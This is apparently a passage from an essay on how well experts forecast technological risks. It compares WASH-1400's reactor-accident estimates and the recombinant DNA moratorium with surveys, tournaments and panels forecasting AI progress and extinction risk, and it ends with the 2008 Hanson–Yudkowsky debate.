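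Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is four times the predicted rate. The first two occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, now counts the same three accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years, or about three times the predicted rate.

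Other counts are less favorable. Rose and Sweeting's *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten cases of core damage in 19,000 reactor-years, but many were at experimental reactors, and most happened early.

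Three accidents are weak evidence that WASH-1400's core-melt figure was wrong. If the figure were right for every reactor in the world, three or more accidents would occur in 20,000 reactor-years about 8 percent of the time. The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. American plants have had one core melt in 4,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, and WASH-1400's figure implies about a one in five chance of at least one in that time.

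The study did much worse on costs. It put the chance of an accident causing about $1 billion of damage outside the plant at 1 in a million per reactor-year. At that rate, there would be only a 2 percent chance of such an accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Fukushima cost far more than $1 billion, even allowing for inflation. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) likewise concludes that nuclear accidents costing more than $1 billion are about a hundred times as frequent as safety analyses imply.

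WASH-1400 also overstated its certainty. It said it was unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. In 1977 the MIT physicist Henry Kendall published a critique that, according to the campaign group WISE, found that the study had probably underestimated both the likelihood and the consequences of accidents. The same year, the commission appointed a review group under another physicist, Harold Lewis. His group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it greatly understated its margin of error and that its staff had evaded some good criticisms.

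In January 1979, just over three years after publishing the study, the commission accepted these findings and withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The commission's historian wrote in *The Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 2011) that the accident restored WASH-1400's reputation, because the study had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns.

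Outsiders corrected this overconfidence without waiting for a disaster, largely because Rasmussen's team had published its methods. Dissent also seems to have harmed Kendall's career little. He was a professor at MIT, and in 1990 he shared a Nobel Prize for work on quarks, which was unrelated to his views on reactors.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists were at first worried about recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, because bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease or cancer. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its likely danger. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its funding.

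Nobody could reliably quantify the risk, but researchers could test parts of it. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened bacteria most laboratories used were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Experiments reported in 1979 found that bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumor virus were far less dangerous to animals than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed their rules that year, four years after Asilomar, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments.

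Some scientists had dissented in both directions. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon decided it had been a mistake. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the precautions were much too weak. Both were famous and secure, and younger researchers who had to put off their experiments probably lost more than either did.

The early fears were too high, but the precautions may still have been sensible. If a serious danger has a 5 percent chance of being real, guarding against it will look unnecessary 95 percent of the time. The fears faded because experiments could test them cheaply and biologists badly wanted to get back to work. Their eagerness might have made them too quick to accept reassuring results, though no known epidemic has followed.

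### What AI researchers say

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. It received 2,778 responses, from about 15 percent of those it contacted. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The wording made a large difference. Some respondents were instead asked how likely the same outcomes were to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. This is a narrower event, so it can't be more probable, yet the median answer was higher, at 10 percent. Answers to two nearly identical questions about timing also differed by 69 years. Respondents gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

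The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If all the nonrespondents would have given a lower chance, the share among everyone contacted would be only 6 to 8 percent. That assumption is extreme, but nobody knows how far it is from the truth.

A median can also hide wide disagreement. The mean answers to the extinction questions ranged from about 14 to 19 percent, far above the medians, because a minority gave very high probabilities. Saying that AI researchers think the risk is 5 percent is therefore misleading.

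### A tournament that changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument would reduce such disagreements. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. For four months they made forecasts, exchanged arguments and competed for prizes.

At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, the same odds WASH-1400 gave for a core melt at one reactor. Neither group had changed the other's estimates much. In a follow-up, 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks discussing it with 11 skeptics. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' median stayed near 0.1 percent.

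The participants' continued disagreement is hard to reconcile with Cowen and Hanson's argument that honest people who know each other's estimates should end up agreeing. The participants had read each other's reasons and had money at stake, but each group apparently thought it reasoned better about such questions.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts. Neither group was clearly more accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. For three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given probabilities of 7 to 20 percent to the results AI systems went on to achieve, compared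 with 21 to 44 percent for experts.

These results are a reason to give more weight to the experts' views on the speed of progress. They are much weaker evidence for the experts' views on extinction risk, because a technology can advance quickly without being dangerous. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people's short-term forecasts were and how worried they were about the long term.

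### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100. The survey defined this as affordable AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it does arrive, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the experts' even-odds date is closer to the late 2050s.

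The range from 2039 to 2065 shows a typical expert's uncertainty, which is separate from disagreement among experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also reported wide disagreement about the speed of progress.

The two groups have moved closer together on one question. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap. Events may have persuaded the superforecasters where argument had not, though this was a different panel answering a different question.

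Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The survey asked what length of software task AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate.

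AI researchers have been wrong in the other direction too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Well-known forecasters also tend to change their minds at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows them moving their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The dates alone can't show whether the forecasters were sharing a mood, as noise traders can, or reacting sensibly to the same new AI models.

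There is reasonable evidence that experts recently shared an error about how fast AI would improve. A shared error about extinction risk is much harder to find, because experts have never agreed on a figure. Geologists, by contrast, had a clear consensus when they rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI on their shared blog in 2008, long before most researchers took the subject seriously. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, while Hanson expected many AI systems, and the economy around them, to improve together. They also disagreed about several things that later events have tested.

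| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Systems that learn from data far surpassed it |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than good algorithms | A great deal | Progress has used enormous amounts of it |
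| Will different AI systems be able to share improvements? | Not easily | Yes, as designs become more alike | Most leading systems use similar designs, and improvements spread |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Much less than Hanson thought | Yes | Mixed |

Yudkowsky was clearly right about the first two questions, and Hanson about the next two. Yudkowsky had suggested that a mind as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and anyone who believed him would have been astonished by how much companies later spent on hardware. On the last question, Yudkowsky can point to AlphaGo Zero, which became the best Go player in the world in 2017 without studying a single human game, and Hanson can point to today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing.

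Hanson did slightly better if the question about computing power is given more weight than the one about Cyc, but a different choice of questions could reverse that. Neither man attached probabilities to most of these claims, so nobody can score them as the institute scored its tournament. Their main disagreement is still unresolved because it concerns what will happen once AI can do most AI research by itself.

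### Famous cases and questions that never settle

Like Wegener's story, the cases of the shuttle, WASH-1400 and recombinant DNA are famous for their outcomes, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. Suppose engineers correctly give each of 1,000 technologies a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. On average, one disaster will occur. An inquiry will probably find somebody who predicted it, since almost every technology has critics, and the engineers will look as if they ignored a sound warning. Collecting fears that came to nothing would make the critics look equally foolish. A fairer test starts with forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome, as the tournament did.

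Even that test doesn't work for extinction, because survival until 2100 would barely count against the higher estimate, just as avoiding catastrophe would barely count against the earlier critic's 10 percent estimate. The tournament's organizers also couldn't wait that long, so on such questions they rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say.

LEAP settles its question about artificial general intelligence similarly, by asking whether most of its panelists agree that such AI exists. The institute had to revise its first LEAP report because it had asked panelists a similar question, how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030, and then presented the answers as the chances of different rates of progress.

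Scoring people against each other gives them a reason to think carefully about questions that may never be settled. But it also rewards them for guessing the average opinion, as in Keynes's newspaper competition. If the rest of the group shares a mistake, a member who sees it will score worse for saying so.
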